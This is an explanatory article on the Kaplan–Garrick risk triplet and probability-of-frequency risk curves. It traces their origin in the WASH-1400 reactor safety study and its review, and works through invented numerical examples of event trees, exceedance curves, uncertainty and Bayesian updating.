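# The Kaplan–Garrick risk triplet and probability-of-frequency risk curves

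## Risk curves before 1981

The risk triplet is a definition of risk that two American consultants, Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, set out in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). It treats a risk as a list of scenarios that can lead to harm, each with its likelihood and consequence. Kaplan and Garrick drew the list as a family of curves. Each curve shows how often harm of a given size or worse occurs, and a probability distribution over the curves shows how uncertain those frequencies are. The idea grew out of a dispute over the safety of nuclear power plants. In 2025 and 2026, people who model harm from artificial intelligence have faced the same problem of how to state their uncertainty.

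Engineers can estimate how often car accidents kill people by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known by its document number, WASH-1400, reported about 15 million car accidents in the United States in 1971. One in 300 killed someone, which makes about 50,000 deaths a year. Engineers could not estimate the frequency of reactor core melts this way, because commercial reactors of the usual American type had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a melt. That record rules out frequent meltdowns, but it is too short to distinguish a frequency of one in 1,000 reactor-years from one in a million.

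### From an event tree to a risk curve

WASH-1400 broke rare accidents into more common events, mainly by using event trees. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a large pipe break that drains cooling water from the core, and then lists the systems that affect what follows, in the order they come into play: electric power, emergency core cooling, the removal of radioactive material from the air inside the building, and the containment building. At each system the tree forks, upward for success and downward for failure. Every path from the pipe break to the tip of a branch is one scenario. Four systems give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths, but none of the other systems can run without electric power, so the analyst removes the forks that follow a power failure, which leaves 9 paths.

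The frequency of a scenario is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the chance of each success or failure along the path. Most of the failure chances came from fault trees, in which the analyst starts with the failure of a whole system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. If a system needs both alternating and direct current, losing either is enough, so the analyst adds the chances, and two chances of 0.001 give about 0.002. If either of two power supplies will do, both must fail, and the analyst multiplies. Multiplying is valid only when the failures are independent. A single fire, or a maintenance mistake repeated on both supplies, can disable them together, and the product is then far too small. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and much of the later argument about WASH-1400 concerned how to account for it.

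Here is a small event tree with invented numbers. A large pipe break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years (10⁻³). After a break, electric power fails one time in 10,000 and emergency cooling one time in 100. If the core melts while the power is on, the containment building breaks open early one time in ten. Three scenarios in this tree end in deaths.

| Scenario after the pipe break | Frequency per reactor-year | Deaths | Frequency of that many deaths or more |
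|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails, containment does not break early | 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cooling fails, containment breaks early | 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Power fails, and every other system with it | 10⁻³ × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |

The analyst fills the last column from the bottom. Only the power failure kills 1,000 people, so the entry there is 10⁻⁷. Either the power failure or the early break kills at least 100, so the next entry up is 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and so on to the top. These sums are exceedance frequencies. If scenario i has frequency φᵢ and consequence xᵢ, the exceedance frequency at harm x is

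Φ(x) = Σ φᵢ, summed over every scenario with xᵢ ≥ x.

A plot of Φ(x) against x is a staircase with drops at 1, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that an entry like "pipe break" is a category covering breaks of many sizes, each of which does slightly different damage. They therefore treated the staircase as an approximation to a smooth curve, which they called the risk curve.

### Reading a risk curve

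Risk curves usually have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten. Even the small example would be unreadable on ordinary axes. If 1,000 deaths were at the right edge of a plot 20 centimeters wide, one death would be a fifth of a millimeter from the left. On logarithmic axes the curves typically bend downward, from a nearly flat stretch on the left, at the frequency of any harm at all, to a steep drop on the right at the greatest possible harm.

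The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published three points on the risk curve for a single reactor. Accidents with 10 or more early deaths had a frequency of 1 in 3 million per year, those with 100 or more 1 in 10 million, and those with 1,000 or more 1 in 100 million. Each frequency includes all deadlier accidents, so the frequency of accidents that kill between 10 and 99 people is the first minus the second, or about 1 in 4.3 million per year. These frequencies do not predict when an accident will happen. The study team warned that an event with a frequency of once in 10,000 years could still happen this century.

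The team formally defined risk as frequency multiplied by the size of the harm, but acknowledged that very different accidents can have the same product. One accident a year that kills one person and one accident in 10,000 years that kills 10,000 both average one death a year. People generally tolerate the single large accident far less, and a risk curve at least distinguishes the two.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

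A risk curve describes chance but does not show how far to trust the curve. If a gardener sows ten seeds of a variety that sprouts nine times in ten, all ten will sprout about 35 percent of the time, and the gardener cannot learn whether this will happen in a particular sowing by studying the variety further. This chance variation, which remains even when all the frequencies are known, is called stochastic variability or aleatory uncertainty.

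An unlabeled packet may hold fresh seed that sprouts nine times in ten, or old seed that sprouts five times in ten. The chance that all ten seeds come up is 35 percent if the seed is fresh and 0.1 percent if it is old. The gardener's doubt about which seed the packet holds is state-of-knowledge, or epistemic, uncertainty, and a trial sowing would soon reduce it.

A single risk curve shows how often accidents of each size occur if the frequencies in the event tree are right. Uncertainty about how often a pump fails, or about whether two pumps tend to fail together, makes the position of the curve uncertain, and a single curve cannot show that uncertainty.

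### The Reactor Safety Study

Earlier attempts to put numbers on reactor accidents had gone badly. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate of the worst damage an accident could cause. The agency had no usable probabilities. Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US nuclear regulator, that some experts refused to supply any. For an update in the mid-1960s, a contractor put the frequency of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure means one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The agency did not believe the estimate and left the update unpublished.

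In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see that update, and the agency eventually answered with a new study. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Hanauer had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" In Britain, F. R. Farmer had already drawn a line on a frequency plot in 1967 to separate tolerable accidents from intolerable ones.

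Rasmussen's team of about 60 people took three years and spent about four million dollars. They analyzed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to the 100 plants that the country expected to have by about 1980. They put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They estimated that most melts would kill nobody in the short term, because the harm also depends on the size of the release, the weather and the number of people downwind. The team calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of those three factors and used the results to build separate exceedance curves for early deaths, cancers, property damage and other harms.

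The pages people remembered were in the Executive Summary, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the work in January 1975, set the early-death curve for 100 reactors beside curves for other hazards. Non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The 100 reactors together would cause 1,000 or more early deaths about once in a million years, the same frequency the team gave for meteorites. The comparison also shows why curves are useful, since the ranking of two hazards can change with the number of deaths. Airplane crashes killed 100 or more people about once in two years and earthquakes about once in 20, but for 1,000 or more deaths the frequencies were about once in 2,000 years for crashes and once in 50 for earthquakes.

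The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, which a quick reader could miss. By the team's figures, a reactor accident with a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year would also cause about 170 additional cancers a year, most of them within a few decades.

The Executive Summary plotted the nuclear risk as a single curve and gave the uncertainty in a note underneath, as factors of 1/5 and 5 on the probabilities and 1/4 and 4 on the consequences. ("Probability" here meant what Kaplan and Garrick would call frequency.) For the point at 1,000 deaths and one in a million per year, these factors give ranges of 250 to 4,000 deaths and one in 5 million to one in 200,000 per year. The note gave no confidence level for the factors and applied the same ones along the whole curve, although the far end depended on the rarest combinations of events.

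Most of the component failure rates in the calculation were uncertain by a factor of 3 or 10 in either direction, and a few by a factor of 30. Multiplying uncertain numbers widens the spread, but adding up many scenarios lets some errors cancel, so a final uncertainty of a factor of 5 was possible, though it depended heavily on the errors being independent.

### The Lewis committee's review

In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings on WASH-1400 and told the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) appeared that September. The group judged event trees and fault trees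 sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply them well enough to give high confidence that core melts were much less frequent than the upper limit set by operating experience.

The committee could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It thought the factor of 5 was too small but did not offer a better number.

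Its most telling example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team needed to estimate the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If one in a hundred single failures causes the other two rods to fail as well, the chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The team treated these results as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

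Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think that the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The arbitrariness of the procedure, they wrote, "boggles the mind". The calculation used a single figure to replace uncertainty about which model of common-cause failure was right, although that uncertainty spanned a factor of a million. The committee preferred an estimate from experience. One shutdown system had failed during a test in 659 reactor-years of operation, which implied a failure chance of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. That was four to five times the WASH-1400 figure, a much smaller gap than the argument over the three rods might suggest.

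Other complaints were less dramatic but probably as important. The team had extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without estimating the uncertainty this added, even though many reactors lacked a pump control that made one kind of core melt a tenth as likely at Peach Bottom. Some distributions rested on only a few data points. The final bounds did not account for errors in some parts of the calculation, including the biological effects of radiation.

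The committee gave less weight to a confusion between the median and the mean, which it regarded as a matter of clear writing. The team had fitted log-normal distributions, which look like a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, and some readers took the reported medians for means. The gap between the two grows with the width of the bounds. If the 95th percentile is 5 times the median, the mean is about 1.6 times the median; if it should have been 10 times the median, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. Understating the uncertainty therefore also understates the mean frequency, even when the median is correct.

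Not everyone agreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the committee's findings with those of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and concluded that the WASH-1400 mean was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too small. The company had been a contractor on the original study, so its defense of the central estimate deserves some caution. Its finding on the error bars is harder to discount because it went against the company's own earlier work. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he believed that Rasmussen also accepted that the study had understated its uncertainty.

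In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary of WASH-1400. Two months later a small loss of coolant led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The report had identified small losses of coolant as an important source of risk. According to Bartel, the regulator then funded studies to address the committee's criticisms.

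Kaplan and Garrick submitted their paper in July 1980. They wrote that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, someone in the room asks, "How confident are you in the curve?" In a footnote to this passage, they named the uncertainty of the risk curves as the Lewis committee's major criticism of WASH-1400.

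## Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk

Kaplan and Garrick answered the question about confidence in two steps. They first defined risk as a list of scenarios with a probability for each, which gives one risk curve. They then replaced each probability with an uncertain frequency, which gives a family of curves. Their paper appeared in the first issue of *Risk Analysis*, the journal of the new Society for Risk Analysis. The society's members could not agree on what "risk" meant, and it had appointed a committee to define the word. According to Kaplan's *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), the committee gave up after four years and asked only that authors explain their own usage.

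### Risk, uncertainty and hazard

Kaplan and Garrick begin with the ordinary meaning of risk, which requires both uncertainty and possible damage. An heir waiting to learn whether an estate is worth one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk, because neither outcome is a loss. Risk also differs from hazard, which is a source of danger, such as the ocean. Crossing the ocean is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the liner is a safeguard. Kaplan and Garrick wrote this as a symbolic equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, to make the point that adding safeguards reduces a risk but never brings it to zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger from it.

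In Kaplan and Garrick's definition, risk depends on the observer. Their example is a Los Angeles case in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have seen no risk in reaching for his mail, but anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a great one. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that some other, absolute risk exists. They wrote that whenever people tried to identify that absolute risk, it turned out to be somebody else's perceived risk.

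### The risk triplet

A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), in which s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N.

In this first-level definition, p is a degree of confidence that the scenario will occur. The scenarios must not overlap, or the analyst would count the same event twice. The list should also be complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a category for all the scenarios nobody had thought of. Without the probabilities, the pairs (s, x) describe the hazard.

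The analyst draws the risk by turning the list into a staircase and then a risk curve, as with the pipe breaks, but using probabilities instead of frequencies.

Damage can have several dimensions, such as lives and property, and the curve then becomes a surface. Kaplan and Garrick took an example from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail. For a 1,000-mile journey, a table gave the probability that N or more people would each receive a radiation dose of D or more from an accident. This probability was 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ for at least one person receiving the smallest dose in the table, and 2.63 × 10⁻⁶ for at least 1,000 people each receiving a dose 1,000 times larger. A single curve could show these probabilities only for a fixed dose or a fixed number of people.

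In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick wrote that the risk curve is the risk. Kaplan later took the stricter view that risk is neither a number nor a curve, because only the set of triplets is "big" enough to hold the idea. The stricter view seems right, because two plants can have the same risk curve even if pipe breaks cause nearly all the deaths at one and fires cause nearly all the deaths at the other. Engineers would need to make different repairs at each plant, and they could learn this only from the list of scenarios.

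### Why probability times consequence is not enough

Many people define risk as probability times consequence, and the Reactor Safety Study team had done much the same. Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence." One reason was that very different accidents can have the same product, a weakness the team had acknowledged. With many scenarios, the sum of the products is the expected damage, which is the area under the risk curve.

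In the pipe-break example, the expected harm is 9 × 10⁻⁶ × 1 + 10⁻⁶ × 100 + 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 0.000209 deaths per reactor-year. A reactor whose only possible accident killed one person about once in 4,800 years would have the same expected harm, but it could never kill 1,000 people in a single accident.

People still use the product, probably because single numbers are easy to add and compare. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, a web page about a reactor study, calls the product the "traditional definition" of risk, lists the three questions beside it as the "risk triplet", and adds a fourth about how confident analysts are in their answers. The NRC's online glossary entry, *Risk*, defines the word as the combined answer to the three questions and does not mention the product. Bedford and Cooke's textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2001) takes its definition largely from the 1981 paper. Usage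 still varies. Paté-Cornell (2025) cites the 1981 paper for computing both probabilities and consequences, but notes that "risk" can also mean only the probability that a system fails.

### From probabilities to uncertain frequencies

The fourth question asks how confident the analyst is in the curve. Under the first-level definition, p already expresses confidence, so the question becomes "How confident are you in your state of confidence?", which seems to have no answer. Kaplan and Garrick thought there was a valid idea behind it, and they used the notion of frequency to express it.

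Kaplan and Garrick imagined taking a course of action, such as running a reactor for a year, a vast number of times. Each scenario's frequency φᵢ is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of trials. Together the frequencies give one risk curve, which would be a measured result, like the outcome of any other experiment.

Nobody has run the experiment, so nobody knows which curve it would produce. The analyst therefore gives each frequency a probability density pᵢ(φᵢ), a curve whose area between any two values is the probability that the true frequency lies between them. If only a few values are plausible, a short list of values with their probabilities does the same job. The triplets become

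R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)},

and this is the second-level definition. Frequency describes what would happen in the imagined trials, and probability describes how much the analyst knows about it.

### Why the average frequency is the probability of the next event

The authors used a coin to show how the two levels fit together. Someone can ask for the probability of heads on the next toss, and the answer is one number. Someone can also ask what fraction of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, and an honest answer is a probability density over the possible fractions. The density contains the answer about the next toss:

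P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ.

If the coin's frequency of heads is φ, the probability of heads on the next toss is φ. The person does not know φ, so the overall probability of heads is the average of the possible values of φ, weighted by their probabilities.

The gardener's unlabeled packet works the same way. Suppose the gardener thinks the seed is equally likely to be fresh, with a sprouting frequency of 0.9, or old, with a frequency of 0.5. The probability that the next seed sprouts is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The gardener cannot recover the two possibilities from 0.7, which matters when sowing more than one seed. The probability that ten seeds all sprout is the average of 35 percent and 0.1 percent, or about 17 percent. A gardener who kept only the 0.7 and treated it as a known frequency would get 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent.

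### Building the family

To get from uncertain frequencies to a family of risk curves, the analyst again works from the worst scenario upward, but now adds uncertain numbers. Let Φᵢ be the frequency of damage xᵢ or greater. Then Φᵢ = φᵢ + Φᵢ₊₁, because damage of at least xᵢ comes either from scenario i or from something worse. If the uncertainty about φᵢ is independent of the uncertainty about the worse scenarios, the density Πᵢ of the sum is

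Πᵢ(Φ) = ∫ pᵢ(φ) Πᵢ₊₁(Φ − φ) dφ, with φ running from 0 to Φ.

Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. Scenario i contributes φ to the total Φ, and the worse scenarios contribute the remaining Φ − φ. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the two parts and adds up the results for every possible split. When each distribution is a short list of values, the analyst adds every pair of values and multiplies their probabilities. Kaplan's *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (1981) made this a general rule by replacing each uncertain number in a calculation with a distribution, and each arithmetic operation with the matching operation on distributions.

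A hypothetical facility has three accident scenarios. The first kills one person and has a known frequency of 0.01 a year. The second kills 10 and has a frequency of either 0.001 or 0.003 a year, which the analyst thinks are equally likely. The third kills 100 and has a frequency of 0.00001 a year with probability 0.9 or 0.001 a year with probability 0.1.

The worst outcome is 100 deaths, so the exceedance frequency there is that outcome's own frequency, 0.00001 or 0.001. At 10 deaths, the analyst adds each of these to 0.001 and to 0.003, which makes four combinations. The first, 0.00001 + 0.001, has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. At one death, the analyst adds 0.01 to each of the four sums, so the family has four curves.

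| Curve | 1 death or more, per year | 10 deaths or more | 100 deaths or more | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01101 | 0.00101 | 0.00001 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.01301 | 0.00301 | 0.00001 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.01200 | 0.00200 | 0.00100 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.01400 | 0.00400 | 0.00100 | 0.05 |
| Mean curve | 0.012109 | 0.002109 | 0.000109 | |

The probabilities in the table depend on the assumption that the frequencies are independent. Kaplan and Garrick also gave a version of the formula for dependent frequencies, and this case is probably common, because one source of uncertainty often affects several scenarios. Suppose both of the higher frequencies would result from poor maintenance, so that the 100-death accident can have the frequency 0.001 only if the 10-death accident has the frequency 0.003. Curve C then disappears, and the probabilities of A, B and D become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The probability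 of the highest curve doubles, but the mean curve does not change.

The analyst may also be unsure how much damage a scenario would do. In their appendix, Kaplan and Garrick handled this by having a scenario contribute its frequency at each damage level x that it would exceed, and zero at the other levels. For example, if an accident with a known frequency of 0.01 a year would kill either 5 people or 50, and the analyst has no idea which, the frequency of 10 or more deaths is either 0.01 a year or zero, with equal probability.

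This treats the damage as a fixed number that the analyst does not know. If the accident instead killed 5 people in calm weather and 50 in wind, and the wind blew half the time, the frequency of 10 or more deaths would be 0.005, with no uncertainty. The average frequency is 0.005 in both cases, but unknown damage produces a wide family of curves, while varying weather produces a single curve. An analyst who means the second case should split the accident into two scenarios, one for calm weather and one for wind.

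### The mean curve

At each level of damage, the analyst can average the frequencies in the family, weighted by their probabilities. The result is the mean curve. At 100 deaths the mean is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109 a year.

The median at 100 deaths is 0.00001, because that value has a probability of 0.9. The mean is about eleven times the median, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from a possibility to which the analyst gives a probability of only 0.1. At one death, the four curves all lie between 0.011 and 0.014, so it hardly matters whether the analyst reports the mean or the median.

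Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that going to the second level had "lost nothing", because the mean curve brings back the first-level definition. The average frequency of damage x or greater is the probability of damage x or greater on the next trial, just as the average frequency of heads was the probability of heads on the next toss. This is exact when frequency is measured per trial and each trial can have at most one occurrence. For a yearly frequency, it is a close approximation as long as the frequency is small. For example, a mean frequency of 0.0121 a year corresponds to a probability of about 0.0120 of at least one accident next year.

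The mean curve is less reliable over long periods. The probability of at least one 100-death accident in 1,000 years is about 1 percent if the frequency is 0.00001 per year and about 63 percent if it is 0.001. Weighting these results by the probabilities of the two frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, gives about 7 percent. Treating the mean frequency, 0.000109, as the known frequency gives about 10 percent.

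### Whole curves and percentiles

Kaplan and Garrick described the family of curves in two ways and moved between them without comment. They first wrote that the curve is uncertain, so the analyst should put a probability distribution over the space of possible curves, as in the table of four curves. They then drew the family as a set of curves labeled by cumulative probability. To read that diagram, one picks a level of damage, goes up to the curve labeled 0.90, and reads off a frequency. The analyst is 90 percent confident that damage of that size or worse occurs no more often than that.

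In the invented facility, the four possible frequencies at 10 deaths are 0.00101, 0.002, 0.00301 and 0.004, with probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. The first three probabilities add up to 0.95, so the analyst is 95 percent confident that the frequency is no higher than 0.00301. The convolution in the appendix produces a separate distribution like this at each level of damage, but does not show which frequency at 10 deaths goes with which frequency at 100. Someone who had only those distributions could not tell that a facility with 0.00301 at 10 deaths must have 0.00001 at 100, as on curve B. An analyst can compute the percentiles from the whole curves but cannot rebuild the curves from the percentiles, and a line that joins the percentiles need not match any curve in the family.

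Later analysts drew the distinction more clearly. The appendix on risk curves in the National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a review of a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, describes the usual procedure. A computer draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates a risk curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the curves shows how much confidence to place in the assessment. Because a plot of all the curves is crowded, analysts often publish the mean and a few percentiles at each level of damage instead.

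A plot of these curves gets crowded quickly. Two uncertain scenarios with two values each make four curves, and ten make 1,024. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, generated 10,256 curves for one coastal dike example, drew 50 of them, and plotted the percentile curves separately. Kaplan and Lin (1987), in *An Improved Condensation Procedure in Discrete Probability Distribution Calculations*, complained of the "spaghetti" that results from combining distributions over curves, and proposed a "vertical" way of merging them to make the family regular.

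### Same evidence, same risk

Kaplan and Garrick held that risk depends on the observer, but only through what the observer knows. The man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox and the onlookers disagreed about the risk because they knew different things. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that "two rational beings given the identical evidence must assess the risk identically", and in this sense they called the second-level definition "absolute" and "objective". They took the idea from unpublished notes by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability describes a state of knowledge but does not depend on the personality of the person who has it.

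The rule that turns evidence into probabilities is Bayes' theorem. The authors' example was the frequency of turbine trips, or sudden shutdowns of the turbine, at a particular power plant. The analyst starts with a density that reflects general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants, called the prior. The plant's own record then raises the probability of frequencies that would have made that record likely, and lowers the others:

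p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) ÷ p(E),

where E is the evidence, p(E | φ) is the probability of seeing it if the frequency is φ, and p(E) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 100 facilities just like the invented one have run for ten years each without a 100-death accident. If the frequency is 0.00001 a year, a clean record of 1,000 facility-years has a probability of 0.99, and if the frequency is 0.001 the probability is 0.37. The analyst who began with a probability of 0.1 for the higher frequency should now hold

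0.1 × 0.37 ÷ (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04.

The mean frequency falls from 0.000109 to about 0.00005. Anyone who started from the same prior and the same record would have to get the same result.

The difficulty is that the result depends on the prior. A second analyst who began with a probability of 0.3 for the higher frequency would end with about 0.14, and with a mean about three times as high as the first analyst's. Kaplan and Garrick would presumably reply that the two analysts must have had different background knowledge. That claim is hard to test, because Kaplan and Garrick offered no rule for turning background knowledge into a prior. After 10,000 facility-years without an accident, both analysts would regard the higher frequency as all but ruled out, but nobody has that much data on rare accidents.

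The dispute over the control rods was of this type, because the two bounds gave no reason to prefer one kind of average to the other.

Kaplan, who called himself an "extremist Bayesian", later suggested reducing such disagreements by asking experts only for their evidence, never for their opinions. The group would list what actually happened in each case, separate from anyone's interpretation, and revise the list until everyone accepted it. They would then apply Bayes' theorem to one item at a time. This would probably remove many disagreements that come from unshared information, but the group would still have to choose its starting probabilities and decide how strongly an ambiguous item should count.

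Two careful observers can also disagree about the list of scenarios. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, acknowledged that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different lists for the same problem. The observers must also agree on what counts as damage, for example whether to include later cancers. The claim about rational beings is more plausible as a standard for discussion between analysts who already agree on the scenarios and the measure of harm than as a prediction of their behavior.

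### What one number leaves out

Two risk curves can cross, as those for airplane crashes and earthquakes did in the Reactor Safety Study, and then neither risk is larger at every level of damage. To rank such risks, the analyst has to reduce each curve to a single number. In Kaplan and Garrick's method, the analyst picks a function u(x) that measures how bad each level of damage is, multiplies it by the probability of that damage, and adds up the results. With a family of curves, the analyst does this for every curve and averages the answers, weighted by each curve's probability. Kaplan and Garrick called the results "figures of demerit".

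If u(x) is the number of deaths, curves A, B, C and D give 0.021, 0.041, 0.12 and 0.14 expected deaths a year, and the weighted average is 0.0409. The 100-death accident accounts for about a quarter of this average. If u(x) is the square of the number of deaths, to reflect people's disproportionate dread of large accidents, the 100-death accident accounts for more than four-fifths. The choice of u(x) therefore determines which scenario looks worth fixing, but someone who sees only the final number cannot tell which u(x) was used.

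Kaplan and Garrick allowed such reductions but warned of "a great loss of information". For example, an average can hide a reason to investigate further. In the invented facility, the 100-death accident causes 0.0109 expected deaths a year on average. Suppose the owner would pay for a repair that eliminated this accident only if it saved at least 0.05 expected deaths a year. Based on the average, the repair is not worth making. But if the accident's frequency is really 0.001 a year, the repair would save 0.1 expected deaths a year and would be worth making. A study to find out whether the frequency is that high might be well worth its cost, but the owner could not tell this from the average alone.

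Kaplan and Garrick preferred to put the families of curves for two designs side by side and ask whether the safer one was worth its extra cost. They thought this would also replace "relative risk", which analysts had introduced to compare designs when they had little confidence in the absolute numbers. Relative risk deserves a little more credit than they gave it. Suppose design B halves the frequency of the 100-death accident, whatever that frequency is. If the frequency for design A could be 0.00001 or 0.001, then for design B it could be 0.000005 or 0.0005. Design B is safer in either case, because the same unknown affects both designs. But the two families overlap over most of their range, so a reader who sees them side by side might conclude that nobody knows which design is safer. Only a direct comparison of the two, such as relative risk, shows that design B is safer.

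### Acceptable risk

Kaplan and Garrick thought the long debate over "What is the acceptable risk?" had failed because the question was wrong. The minor difficulty was that risks cannot always be ranked. The major one was that nobody accepts a risk for its own sake. "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" they wrote. People accept risks in return for benefits, and even then they should refuse a risk if they could get the same benefit more safely or reduce the risk at small cost.

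For Kaplan and Garrick, the right question is which option offers the best combination of cost, benefit and risk. The risk that comes with the best option is acceptable, and all the others are unacceptable, "even if smaller". A ferry that kills one passenger in ten million crossings is unacceptable if a bridge at the same price would kill one in a hundred million. A more dangerous ferry may be acceptable to islanders who have no other way to reach a hospital. The alternatives also include other uses of the money, and Kaplan and Garrick suggested that spending on car safety, drinking water or sulfur dioxide control might reduce risk by much more than a safer reactor design would.

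Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the NRC. They concluded that problems of acceptable risk are decisions between alternatives, and that no "all-purpose number" can express the risk a society accepts. They were much more doubtful about objectivity than Kaplan and Garrick. They argued that values enter every such decision, starting with which options and consequences people choose to consider, and that searching for an objective method is likely to hide those values from the people who use it. Kaplan and Garrick claim objectivity only for the assessment of the risk, so the two positions are compatible, but choosing what to count as damage is partly a matter of assessment and partly a matter of decision.

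Sixteen years after the 1981 paper, Kaplan was still complaining that regulators set a maximum dose or concentration, like a speed limit, and agonized over where to put it without first analyzing the decision. He acknowledged that a public decision affects people with different interests, and thought regulators should choose on behalf of the community as a whole.

The 1981 paper did not address the problem that the people who bear a risk are often not the people who benefit. The best option for the community may be a bad one for those who live next to the plant. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, agreed that nobody should judge a risk apart from the technology's benefits, but argued that the judgment must also consider the views of everyone who may be exposed.

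## When it makes sense to give a frequency a probability

Under Kaplan and Garrick's second-level definition, the analyst assigns a probability distribution to a frequency, which makes sense only if the frequency exists. Few people would doubt that one exists for a coin or a packet of seed. The question is harder for a particular reactor, which will run for a few decades and may have no exact duplicate, and risk analysts have disagreed about it since 1981.

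### An experiment nobody can run

Kaplan and Garrick called frequency a "hard" measurable number, even if it could be measured only in a thought experiment. In a footnote to their turbine example, they explained that the frequency of trips was the average number per year if the plant ran for "millions, and millions of years".

Kaplan and Garrick used a lottery basket to define probability separately from frequency. The basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, and someone draws one blindfolded. Kaplan and Garrick proposed that everyone call their confidence of drawing 632 or less "probability 0.632". Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is then exactly as confident in the horse as in drawing 632 or less. Nobody has to imagine running the race many times. When people objected that there was too little data to use probability, Kaplan and Garrick replied that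 without enough data "there is nothing else one can do".

The basket comparison explains the probability well enough, but the frequency is harder to interpret. No plant could run for millions of years, because its pipes would corrode within decades, so it is easier to imagine millions of copies of the plant running for one year each. The analyst must then decide how alike the copies are.

Suppose the plant has a weld that nobody can inspect. One in ten welds from the same factory has a flaw. A flawed weld breaks with a frequency of 0.01 a year and a sound one with a frequency of 0.0001. If every copy of the plant has the same weld as the real one, the frequency of a break is 0.01 with probability 0.1, or 0.0001 with probability 0.9. If each copy gets its own weld from the factory, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109 a year, with no uncertainty about it. The mean is 0.00109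 in both cases. The width of the family of curves therefore depends partly on which experiment the analyst had in mind, and a reader cannot tell from the curves which one it was.

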